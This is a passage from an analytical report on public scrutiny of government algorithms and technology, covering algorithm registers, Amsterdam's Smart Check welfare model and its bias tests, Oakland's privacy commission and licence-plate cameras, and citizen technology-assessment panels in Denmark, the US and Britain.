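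Parliaments and auditors have also used registers, mainly to scrutinise the registers themselves. The UK's Public Accounts Committee and the US Government Accountability Office both used published lists to hold government to a promise. At best, this scrutiny leads to more entries and better data, which may later help someone question a particular system.

Readers of a register can notice that an entry has disappeared, as Cath and Jansen did in Amsterdam, and can ask for an explanation, an assessment or a correction, but they cannot force the operator to provide one.

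Courts, auditors and transparency councils can demand that governments explain their algorithms. Dutch judges could strike down the legal basis for SyRI, and Spain's transparency council could order the release of BOSCO's specification. Rotterdam's audit office found many more algorithms than the city had registered.

However, legal powers do not always secure disclosure. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings in requesters' favour that Spain's central government had not fully obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. Lawsuits are also expensive and slow. Civio asked for BOSCO's code in 2018 and won its case almost seven years later.

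A good register could make these powers easier to use. Civio had to hear from dozens of rejected applicants before it knew what to look for. If an entry names a system, its supplier and its assessments, a campaigner can request a particular document, and that request is harder to refuse as too broad. A register could also help an audit office decide which systems to examine first. But if the operator leaves its riskiest system off the register, it may direct attention to the wrong systems.

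### Corrections that nobody reports

SyRI, the visa tool and BOSCO are well known because people fought over them in public. Redden and colleagues' method favoured such cases because it relied partly on news reports and experts' memories, and they warned that their list might be incomplete. Even if data teams often dropped doubtful variables while filling in register forms, those corrections would be very unlikely to appear on the list.

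Agencies can also withdraw algorithms with little publicity. Spain's police had promoted Veripol, an AI tool meant to detect false crime reports, but stopped using it in October 2024. Civio covered the withdrawal the following year after asking what had become of the tool, and reported that Veripol's results lacked legal validity and that the underlying problem was reliability.

The count of 61 is also limited because it includes only systems that governments stopped or banned. It can show that campaigners and journalists were often involved, but not how often they failed. If they criticised 200 other systems that are still running, press coverage would look much less powerful. To find out, researchers would need to follow every system that attracted serious criticism, including those still in use.

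The Dutch register may be a better place to look for quiet withdrawals, because it keeps retired systems on the list. Researchers could ask each authority why it stopped using a system and check the answer against council papers, contracts and old impact assessments. Many systems may have been retired because a contract or pilot ended. Authorities may have dropped others because an official noticed a fault while preparing the register entry, which would be the first direct evidence that registration changes what authorities do.

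## Panels that review a particular system

Amsterdam built Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city described the system, since retired, in the Dutch register and asked a panel of benefit recipients and their advocates for advice on it. Elected councillors debated it, and journalists later obtained the code. Few systems have had so much outside attention, which makes Smart Check a useful case for studying a panel's effect, but also makes that effect harder to separate from the effects of other scrutiny.

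### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. An investigation can delay payments. A city adviser told MIT Technology Review that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong (also available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

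The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

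The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each piece of information contributed to a score. It used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could inherit any bias in the caseworkers' choices. Those cases also differed from ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was partly a matter of judgement.

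### The register entry

Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the register in spring 2023, shortly before the live pilot. The entry, available in automatic translation as *Researchworthiness*, lists the kinds of data and links to a data protection assessment. It also explains that an investigator checks every flag before a colleague starts a full investigation, and that a third employee makes the final decision. A resident could learn a good deal from the entry, but it does not mention that a year earlier the city's own panel had advised it to stop the project.

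The city last edited the entry in September 2025. It lists the system as out of use, with an end date of September 2023, but much of the text still describes the pilot as if it were under way. It still includes claims, made before the model was tried on live applications, that the model selects applications better than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. It doesn't include the pilot's results or the reason the system was withdrawn.

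### What the panel was asked

Dutch welfare law requires municipalities to involve benefit recipients in policy. Amsterdam did this through its Participation Council (Participatieraad), which had up to 15 members. Some received benefits and others represented interest groups. Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), published by the city's research platform, recounts the consultation from the city's side.

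Staff presented the project in late 2021. They covered its purpose, the data and variables, an analysis of bias and the effect on daily work, then answered questions. Two more meetings followed. The panel therefore examined the system in some detail, with its developers present, while they could still change it.

In March 2022 the panel advised the city to stop. Members thought treating a person's age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. They also objected to the lack of democratic control and to processing everybody's data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told MIT Technology Review.

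Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the panel would ever have approved Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. He may be right about the outcome, but the members' objections were specific, and others shared their distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which offering benefit recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of it.

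The city carried on but changed the model. Both the city and the journalists report that developers dropped variables, including age, because of the panel's feedback. This is fairly good evidence that the panel influenced the system, because the panel had named age and those who removed it say the feedback was the reason. It is not conclusive, since the developers already intended to exclude sensitive characteristics and might have dropped age anyway.

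### Bias tests and four ways to measure fairness

The panel gave its advice two months before the city had its first serious test results. In May 2022 the analytics team ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators reviewed the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. A flag counted as a false positive if the application did not need investigating.

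Whether the results were fair depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
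| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The results differ because the two groups had different shares of applications labelled worth investigating, which the figures imply were about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. When these shares differ, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

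Amsterdam chose the second measure, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. The choice was reasonable, given the harm an investigation can do to someone, but it was also political. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, later said that questions such as what counts as bias are "where politics comes in". The council learned about the project only in March 2023, long after staff had chosen the measure.

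The first model failed the city's own test. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training:

1. Among cases labelled worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less.
2. Among cases labelled not worth investigating, they did the reverse.
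3. They trained the model again, so that a non-Western nationality no longer went together with suspicion to the same degree.

The correction nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The team did not try to correct the gap between men and women. Full-time parents with nothing to investigate were already more likely than others to be flagged, and the correction widened that difference. The city had not checked the results for parents, so this came out only when journalists did.

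### The live pilot

The model screened nearly 1,600 live applications over a few months in 2023, and its flags had real consequences. The dates are April to July in the register, April to August in the city's later account, and June to August according to Lighthouse.

The biases changed direction. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
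|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before Smart Check | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested on past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, tested on past applications | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot result was therefore closer to the caseworkers' own pattern than to the result of either earlier test, and nobody has explained why. Only a minority of the 1,600 applicants can have been wrongly flagged, so chance could account for part of the 22 per cent gap between women and men. That may be why the city's evaluation called its bias analysis inconclusive while the journalists reported that bias had returned.

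The accounts also disagree about whether Smart Check worked. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's evaluation found that it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding something in an application barely changed. Lighthouse's findings are easier to check because it had the city run Lighthouse's tests on the pilot data and published the totals. Neither side had an ideal comparison, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could see how caseworkers would have handled the same applications.

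Lighthouse thinks the city set the threshold too low, as one would expect with a model trained on cases where suspicion was common. Raising it would have cut the number of investigations but might not have fixed the bias.

### What ended the project

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher and digital rights advocate who had advised the city on its AI systems, recommended that Amsterdam stop the pilot. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced he was ending the pilot. The city council held a technical session on the evaluation in March 2024 and accepted his decision on 17 April.

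In March 2022 the panel asked the city to stop, but the city went on to test the model, correct it and use it on real applicants. The alderman announced the end of the project in November 2023, and the city council confirmed it in April 2024. The city's account therefore overstates the influence of both the panel and the council when it says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in development and that the council ended the project over concerns that echoed the panel's.

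Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives more weight to the failed pilot and says that officials killed the project "as political pressure mounted". There is strong evidence that the pilot's failure led to the decision. Groot Wassink said he stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and the developers had known since 2022 that they would lose the project if they could not correct the bias. If the pilot had shown equal treatment and fewer investigations, he would have had little apparent reason to stop the project then.

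But the results alone did not settle the matter, since De Koning and others on the team saw the same figures and wanted perhaps 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with a biased algorithm and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. His political calculation was sensible in a country where the childcare benefits scandal had brought down a government.

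The timing was also unfavourable for those who wanted another year. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* records that on 30 October 2023 the council had received research that found discrimination and racism in the city's organisation, and a letter about an anonymous complaint of racism in the directorate that ran Smart Check. Neither the city nor the journalists connect this to the algorithm, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

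Auditors had also been pressing the city on bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (10 October 2023), the mayor and aldermen accepted the audit office's advice that they themselves make the decisions about algorithms' fairness and discuss with the council how certain the city should be that bias is absent. They did not mention Smart Check. Six weeks later, Groot Wassink required more certainty that Smart Check was free of bias than the pilot could provide.

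This evidence suggests that the city stopped because of the pilot data, and that it had political reasons for treating an ambiguous result as grounds to stop instead of testing for another year. The panel changed the model but probably wasn't why the city dropped it. It may have had a slower influence, since councillors who already knew that benefit recipients objected would have been more willing to doubt the results, but nobody has documented that.

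The panel no longer existed when the city council accepted the decision. The council had abolished it on 24 January 2024 because an evaluation found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A new advisory council has replaced the panel. Under the city's rules, at least six of its twelve seats should go to benefit recipients or organisations that represent them (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

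Caseworkers went back to screening applicants, although the city's own analysis had found their selections biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always said so. In 2024 the city planned to add random checks to those based on suspicion, which should show whether caseworkers overlook some groups and unfairly target others. These checks may be the most useful result of the project, which cost the city roughly €535,000.

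### Oakland's standing board

The Participation Council dealt with welfare policy in general and came across an algorithm in the course of that work. But some American cities have boards that mainly review surveillance technology. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, began promoting a model law for such reviews in 2016, and more than 20 cities and counties have adopted some version of it.

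The Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California, is one of the best-known boards. It grew out of a dispute over a planned surveillance centre and began work in 2016. It has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the councillor who represents the whole city and one for the mayor. Two were vacant in November 2025, according to the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025).

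The city's surveillance ordinance of 2018 sets out the steps:

1. A department that wants a new surveillance tool writes an impact report and a proposed use policy, which sets out who may use the tool, for what, and how long the data are kept.
2. The commission reviews both in public and recommends that the city council approve, change or reject the proposal. If it takes longer than 90 days, the department can go to the council without its advice.
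3. The council decides. To approve, it has to find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy protects civil liberties.
4. The department reports every year on how it used the tool, and the commission reviews the report.

The council does not have to follow the commission's advice, but it cannot easily avoid hearing it. In Amsterdam, by contrast, elected members found out about Smart Check in the month the city had planned to launch it. The ordinance also requires the department to give its reasons in writing before the money is spent, so opponents can challenge them.

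The commission's routine work is less impressive. On 4 June 2026 it voted on seven reports and requests from departments and approved all of them 5–0, according to the minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The minutes record no discussion of five of the seven. One report covered transmitters for live video from handheld cameras. The commission found that their benefits outweighed their costs, although police had not used them in 2025, according to the commission's agenda.

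The minutes are short drafts, and members may have asked their questions beforehand. Some of the technology is also old and uncontroversial. But the commission endorsed a continued waiver that lets the police crime laboratory omit race from its report on biometric technology, and an outsider would want that information to check for unequal treatment. Five commissioners were present, the minimum for a quorum.

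The discussion of licence-plate readers was more substantial. Police wanted to share data with the public works department and the city attorney to investigate illegal dumping. The commission supported this but asked police to explain in the next annual report whether the wider sharing had been effective. This condition is small, but it gives the next commission a specific question to ask police.

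The commission has also helped to ban some technologies. It supported Oakland's 2019 ban on city departments using facial recognition and the later extension of that ban to predictive policing. The police didn't rely on either technology, which probably made it easier for the council to agree.

### The dispute over licence-plate cameras

In 2025 the commission opposed a camera contract that the police badly wanted. Oakland had about 290 Flock Safety cameras, which read the number plates of passing cars and alert officers to wanted vehicles. The California Highway Patrol owned the cameras, and its contract was about to expire. The police proposed their own two-year contract for $2.25 million, the news site Local News Matters reported. They also wanted 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, access to private cameras that residents and shops volunteered, and a single Flock-run database that would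 hold the footage and plate data for 30 days.

The police cited a fall in carjackings from 40 a month before the cameras arrived to 24 a month afterwards, and in homicides from 104 in 2023 to 55 in 2025. But a violence prevention programme was running at the same time, so the cameras may explain only part of the decline. Opponents worried more about who else could see the data. State and city law forbid Oakland's police from sharing plate data with federal agencies, but the police shared it with 80 other Californian forces. A Highway Patrol officer had already used it to answer a federal request, in breach of state law.

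Oakland's privacy commission voted 4–2 in October to advise the city council against adopting the use policy that police needed before they could connect private cameras, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Two members, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards. They blamed a growing emphasis on mass surveillance in both the council and the commission.

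On 18 November the plan went to the council's public safety committee. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reported that more than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them against the plan. The committee split 2–2, so the plan did not advance. According to campaigners, the rules committee also rejected it two days later.

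On 16 December the full council still approved the expansion by seven votes to one, with Carroll Fife against, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, voted yes. Ken Houston, the councillor who brought the plan back, had said that residents and business owners in his district wanted it and that the city could remove the cameras after 24 months if crime fell.

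The commission was of some use even though it did not change the decision. It forced the police to defend the plan in public and gave opponents a formal objection to cite, but the two members who resigned took their experience with them. Giving an appointed body a veto over elected councillors would raise its own problem of accountability, because councillors answer to voters, many of whom wanted more cameras.

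In June 2026 the commission unanimously passed the annual report on Oakland's Flock cameras, with a finding that they safeguarded civil liberties. But its worry about access continued, and its July agenda included a report on allegations that two regional intelligence networks had obtained data from the cameras in violation of state law. Without a standing board, it is unclear where residents would have heard these allegations discussed.

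### San Diego and the West Midlands

A council can also weaken the board itself, as San Diego's did. The city adopted a similar ordinance in 2022, after residents discovered that police were using cameras in its new streetlights. The following year, the city's Privacy Advisory Board opposed a police plan for 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers, but the council approved it anyway. In 2024 the council amended the ordinance to cover fewer technologies. Officials had complained that reviewing everything took too long, which is plausible for a law that can cover ordinary equipment. But a narrower ordinance leaves departments to decide more on their own, much as the definition of a risky system does in a register.

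An English police force has a different kind of board that deals with algorithms more directly. In 2019 West Midlands Police and the elected commissioner who oversees the force set up an ethics committee to examine data science projects. Its independent members include specialists in law and technology and people with experience of community work. The force's data scientists bring proposals to the committee, which can advise them to proceed, make changes, come back with more information or drop the project. The chief constable makes the final decision. The committee publishes its papers and minutes.

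The committee examined a tool to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had claimed high accuracy, but in 2020 they found a coding error in how they had prepared the data. Once they corrected it, most of the accuracy disappeared, and the police never deployed the tool. The committee's papers made this public. But the developers found the error themselves, so the case is better evidence that review makes problems public than that reviewers detect them.

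Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who was the committee's first chair, has since argued that such a body needs clear law and scientific standards as well as independent members. She knows the committee better than most but also has an interest in its reputation. An outside researcher could use the published minutes to compare what the committee asked for on each project with the version the force eventually used.

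### Experts, appointees and people chosen by lot

Who sits on a board affects which questions it asks. Dutch cities have tried boards made up mainly of specialists, such as Rotterdam's advisory council of academics and Groningen's independent committee on data and technology. The Groningen committee's first advice, *Hoe zet de gemeente gegevens van het Inlichtingenbureau in* (Ethische Commissie Data en Technologie, 2023), examines how the city uses data from a national agency to enforce welfare rules. An alderman requested it, but the committee may also give unsolicited advice.

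The Dutch benefits agency asked an advisory committee two questions about testing an algorithm for bias, which are set out in Adviescommissie Analytics' *Advies Dienst Toeslagen*. The first was whether the risk the algorithm poses to citizens determines if a test is proportionate, given that the test requires protected personal data. The second was which measures of fairness to use. Specialists are well placed to answer these questions. But the agency's questions were about how to test its algorithm, whereas the people on Amsterdam's Participation Council asked whether the city should have one.

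The Participation Council represented the people Smart Check would screen, and its members knew what an investigation feels like, but they lacked the means to test the model. Oakland's commissioners are residents nominated by politicians, so the board's outlook can shift as members are replaced. None of these bodies chooses its members by lottery. A random group would be harder for politicians to stack, and it would include people with no prior interest in the subject. But a standing board needs months to learn how departments describe their systems, and most people chosen at random could not spare that time without pay.

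Random selection would also have given benefit recipients very few seats. Amsterdam had around 35,000 of them at the end of 2024, about one resident in 27, so a board of 15 drawn from the whole population would often have included none. When a system affects one group so heavily, that group has a good claim to more than its proportional share of seats.

### Access, timing and power

| | Participation Council, Amsterdam | Privacy Advisory Commission, Oakland | Ethics committee, West Midlands |
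|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Benefit recipients and interest groups | Residents nominated by councillors and the mayor | Appointed specialists and community members |
| What it sees | Presentations by developers | Impact report, use policy, annual reports | Project proposals and technical papers |
| When | During development | Before approval, then every year | From the proposal onwards |
| Who decides | Alderman, answerable to the city council | City council | Chief constable |
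| Follow-up | None guaranteed | Annual report | Projects can return |

None of the three panels has a veto. They differ most in what happens after they give their advice. Amsterdam's panel advised once and then broke off contact, so it had no part in judging the reweighted model or the pilot. Its strongest argument was that the city could not be sure of avoiding discrimination, and the alderman later stopped the project for that reason. If the city had been required to show the panel the results before the pilot, members could at least have asked why nobody had tested how the model treated parents.

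They might also have needed help to think of that question. Lighthouse's analysis took eight months, even though it had the code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned totals for eight groups of applicants. The method is slow and depends on trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But a board with a modest budget could hire an analyst to use the same method, much as the Philadelphia residents hired their own planners.

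The timing of a review involves a trade-off. The Participation Council could get a variable removed because the model was unfinished, but it had to give its verdict before there were any results. Oakland's commissioners see annual reports on tools in use, but by then the cameras are installed and police have built routines around them. A board that reviewed a system at both points could compare what the operator promised with what happened. Oakland's ordinance comes closest to this, but in June 2026 the commission passed most of its annual reports without any recorded discussion.

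A veto would make a panel's advice harder to ignore, but requiring officials to reply in writing might be almost as effective. If Amsterdam's aldermen had been required in March 2022 to answer the panel point by point and send the reply to the city council, councillors would have heard about Smart Check a year earlier, when the city could still have stopped it before any applicant went through the pilot.

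## Participatory technology assessment

Amsterdam's benefit recipients saw Smart Check while its developers could still drop a variable, but before there were test results to show them. The British scholar David Collingridge described this general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, companies have invested in it, staff have learned to use it and other systems depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

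Participatory technology assessment brings lay people in at an early stage. *Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) quotes two British scientific academies that wanted a public debate on nanotechnology "before deeply entrenched or polarized positions appear".

Residents consulted early about a technology can say what they would want it for, which harms they would refuse to accept, and who should pay when it goes wrong. None of this requires a forecast. Early consultation doesn't make anyone better informed about the future, and a panel of residents will not predict a technology's side effects better than its engineers do. Collingridge put little faith in forecasting and advised decision-makers to prefer technologies and arrangements that they could easily correct later.

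### A Danish consensus conference, step by step

The best-known method, the consensus conference, comes from Denmark, whose parliament set up a technology board in 1986. The board held its first conference a year later, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. It borrowed the format from American medical meetings at which experts tried to agree on new treatments, but replaced the experts with lay people. By 2002 it had held 22 conferences, including ones on electronic identity cards and electronic surveillance.

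The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference* describes the procedure:

1. Staff invite about 1,000 randomly selected adults. From those who want to take part, they choose 14 who differ as much as possible in age, sex, education, occupation and region.
2. The panel reads briefing material and meets for two weekends. Members get to know each other, write the questions for the conference and help to choose the experts.
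3. On the first public day, 12 to 15 experts answer the panel's questions, covering subjects such as biology, law, economics and ethics.
4. On the second morning, the panel questions individual experts, and the audience may join in. The panel then withdraws to write, and works late into the evening on wording that everyone can accept.
5. On the third day, the panel presents its document. The experts may correct factual errors but have no say over the opinions.
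6. The board sends the document to members of parliament, together with the experts' papers.

The panel has more control here than in most consultations, because its members set the questions and the experts have to address them. But it does not represent Denmark's population well, because it has only fourteen members, all of whom volunteered for two weekends of study and a three-day conference.

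Seeking consensus can also hide useful information. Horst and Irwin cite scholars who ask why an agreed statement should help policymakers more than an account of where people still disagree. A member of parliament who reads a unanimous text can't tell whether the panel agreed from the start or settled on wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

The experts at a citizen panel usually do not operate any particular system, so nobody there has to justify a decision already made. Parliament can ignore the panel's reports because they are only advisory, as *Reinventing Technology Assessment* in Issues in Science and Technology points out.

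### What Danish politicians made of it

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) studied 13 past conferences through a postal survey of members of the Danish parliament, in-depth interviews with some of them, and an opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He found that the conferences had influenced debate in parliament and within the parties, and that the 1989 conference on the human genome had led to legislation. Joss concluded that participation works as a facilitating mechanism, and he treats it as part of policy analysis, separate from decision-making.

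The board makes a stronger claim, crediting its conferences with prompting new regulation, including a ban on using genetic tests in hiring and insurance. After the 1987 conference, Parliament also decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. Both would be substantial effects, but Danes were already arguing about biotechnology in the 1980s, and that argument was one reason for setting up the board. Politicians who voted for these measures might have done so without a panel. A survey of their recollections can't show whether the panels changed their votes, because those who favoured a ban had reason to remember that ordinary citizens wanted it too.

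Politicians elsewhere are less enthusiastic. For Carnegie UK's *Parliamentarians perspectives on deliberative democracy* (2026), a polling company asked 100 British MPs in autumn 2025 about citizen deliberation in general. Only 28 per cent thought it could help to solve entrenched problems, and 45 per cent feared that panels would duplicate parliament's work, according to Newswav's *More than a third of MPs polled would not take part*. In a smaller sample of 33 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, 53 per cent thought panels could help with entrenched problems.

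### The American trial of 1997

The United States first tried the Danish method in April 1997, with a citizens' panel on telecommunications and the future of democracy at Tufts University, near Boston. Guston (1998) examined the panel's effects in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*.

A group of universities, non-profit organisations and public funders paid about $64,000 for the panel. Students telephoned roughly 1,000 random numbers and found 125 potential participants. Nine of the 15 panellists came from these calls, and staff recruited the other six through posters and community groups to make the panel more varied. Each panellist received $100 a day for seven days. Sixteen experts spoke, but the organisers couldn't afford to keep them all for the whole event, so the panel never cross-examined them together. Sclove, who helped organise the panel and was one of its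 experts, regretted this in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, because playing experts off against one another helps lay people improve their judgement.

Guston's graduate students interviewed 37 people that autumn, including 14 of the 15 panellists and nearly all the experts. They asked about four possible effects: changes in public decisions, changes in policymakers' thinking, learning by the experts and organisers, and learning by the panellists and the wider public.

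No interviewee could name a law, regulation, budget or other public decision that the panel had changed. Congress had passed a major telecommunications act the year before, so the big decisions had already been made. The organisers briefed the panellists on pending legislation, but the panellists chose to write about broader themes, and several interviewees found the result too general to use. The panel's only federal contacts were an aide to one congressman and an official who had previously worked for the same congressman. None of the three congressional staff whom the students interviewed had shared the report outside their own office.

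The effects on the people who took part were larger. Nine of the 14 panellists said they had learned some or a lot about telecommunications, and all 14 had followed the subject since. Eleven of the 20 experts and organisers said they had learned something about citizen participation, mainly that ordinary people could reason well about a technical subject, though many had believed this beforehand. Only four panellists felt more able to influence public policy.

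This evidence comes from self-reports made months later. But self-reports are more likely to exaggerate a panel's influence than to miss it, so the unanimous answer that the panel did not affect decisions is convincing. A snowstorm may have reduced press coverage, since it kept a New York Times reporter away and filled the local news. Guston accepted that the organisers had mainly wanted to test whether the method would work in America, but he thought that running more panels without a plan for influence would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

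### Knowledge, attitudes and action

Whether the Boston panel failed depends on what it was supposed to do. ITAS's *Technology Assessment in Europe. Between Method and Impact (TAMI)* describes a European project that brought together institutes that carry out technology assessments, including the Danish board, in 2002 and 2003. Participants divided the possible effects of an assessment into three kinds. It can raise knowledge, for example by showing politicians a risk they had overlooked. It can form attitudes, as when opponents start to understand each other or a new subject reaches the political agenda. And it can start action, such as a new law or research programme.

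The project's members thought it naive to expect to trace an assessment to a decision. Politicians hear from many advisers and bargain over interests as well as facts. More often, an assessment changes how they see the problem, which may affect a vote years later.

That is probably true, and it is a good reason not to judge a panel by legislation passed soon afterwards. It also suits the institutes that drew up the list, because almost any well-run project will teach someone something and can therefore count as having an effect. By TAMI's categories, the Boston panel did reasonably well on knowledge, changed some attitudes towards citizen panels and started no action on telecommunications. Someone wrongly flagged by an algorithm would be helped only by action that affected the system itself.

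A Swiss forum on transplant medicine had advantages that the Boston panel lacked, and it shows how organisers can improve a panel's chances of influencing policy. The health ministry was drafting a transplant law at the time, so it helped fund and plan the forum. It then reported the citizens' views in the document that accompanied the bill to parliament. Members of parliament could still disregard those views, but they received them while considering a specific bill.

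### The Danish board loses its grant

Guston attributed the American panel's weakness partly to its lack of ties to a legislature. The Danish board had such ties by law, but parliament still abolished it. On 15 November 2011, all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed to add DKK 300 million to a research reserve and to fund this partly by ending the board's grant. The grant was DKK 10.5 million that year, less than 4 per cent of the increase, according to the abolition bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012).

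Three days after the deal, the heads of similar bodies in other countries, all members of the EPTA network, wrote an open letter to the Danish parliament. They credited the board with a leading role in parliamentary technology assessment (EPTA, 2011), but their protest failed. In June 2012 a non-profit foundation took over the board's work. A parliamentary committee welcomed future cooperation but did not commit parliament to providing any resources.

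The foundation has to earn its income from outside clients. It expected a turnover of about DKK 9 million a year, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, so it would not be much smaller than the old board. But the old board had a guaranteed budget and chose its own subjects, while the foundation has to find someone willing to pay for a project. A ministry or company may not want to fund a public examination of its own technology. The foundation planned rules to limit clients' influence, but these can only protect projects that a client has agreed to fund.

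The bill's explanation is purely financial, and nothing in it suggests that politicians were punishing the board for an unwelcome report. EPTA describes Danish members of parliament as generally appreciative of the board's work, but their requests for hearings had fallen sharply over the previous five years. EPTA attributes this to a hardening divide between left and right, which reduced demand for independent advice.

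The Danish case also counts against the theory that involving the public protects a technology assessment office from closure. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Sclove suggested that the office lacked defenders partly because it had never involved the public. The Danish board had involved the public for 25 years and fared no better. At 14 people each, its 22 conferences up to 2002 would have given about 300 Danes a seat on a panel, far too few for a government to fear losing their support.

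### NASA's choice between two asteroid missions

The strongest American evidence that participatory technology assessment can influence decisions comes from a choice NASA had yet to make. In 2014 the agency was planning to bring material from an asteroid into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could visit it. Engineers had two designs, one to capture a whole small asteroid and the other to land on a larger one and pick up a boulder.

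NASA paid the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST) network to put the choice to the public. Sclove's institute had helped to found ECAST, in line with the proposal in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010) for a new American technology assessment system with citizen participation. That November, just under 200 people attended day-long forums in Phoenix and Boston. They read about both designs, discussed them in small groups with a facilitator, and recorded their individual preferences and reasons. They also considered how to detect dangerous asteroids, how to deflect them, and how NASA should approach Mars.

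The NASA panel avoided the main faults of the 1997 panel. NASA's staff helped frame the questions, the subject was narrow, and the organisers delivered early results before managers made their decision. Participants preferred the plan to collect a boulder from an asteroid, and NASA chose that plan in March 2015.

NASA staff who worked on the project have described the forums as one of the things managers considered. Managers also had strong technical reasons to choose the boulder design. When NASA announced the choice, officials stressed that the design would test more of the technology needed for Mars, although it would cost about $100 million more. Managers might well have chosen it without the forums, so the fact that participants preferred the same design is weak evidence that they influenced the decision. The evidence would be stronger if participants had preferred the other design and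 NASA had changed its plans.

The forums showed that an agency can ask lay people about an engineering decision it has not yet made and get an answer in time to use it. But they could not prevent a later political decision from making that answer moot. The Trump administration dropped the mission from its 2017 budget proposal, and NASA never flew it.

### Conditions for driverless vehicles

Britain's Department for Transport held a public dialogue on self-driving vehicles in 2018, when few people had ridden in one. About 150 people in five places attended a series of workshops. They were willing to accept the vehicles if there was proof of safety, access for people who cannot drive or afford a car, and clear rules on who is responsible after a crash.

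The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers much of this. It requires principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it makes the company behind an authorised system answerable for how the vehicle drives. Counting the matches between the Act and the dialogue could overstate the dialogue's influence, because the government had already asked the Law Commissions, its independent advisers on law reform, to review liability and safety in March 2018. The Commissions then held three consultations of their own, and lawyers would have known without a workshop that responsibility after a crash would be a problem. The dialogue may have shown ministers which assurances the public would insist on, but it is hard to identify a clause that exists because of it.

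The department still had to write the safety principles, which will determine how cautiously the cars drive. In June 2025 it issued a call for evidence on them, and anyone could reply in writing. Manufacturers, insurers and road safety groups are well equipped to do that. The people from the 2018 workshops could also reply, but they would have had to notice the call and do the work unpaid.

### Judging a version that may no longer run

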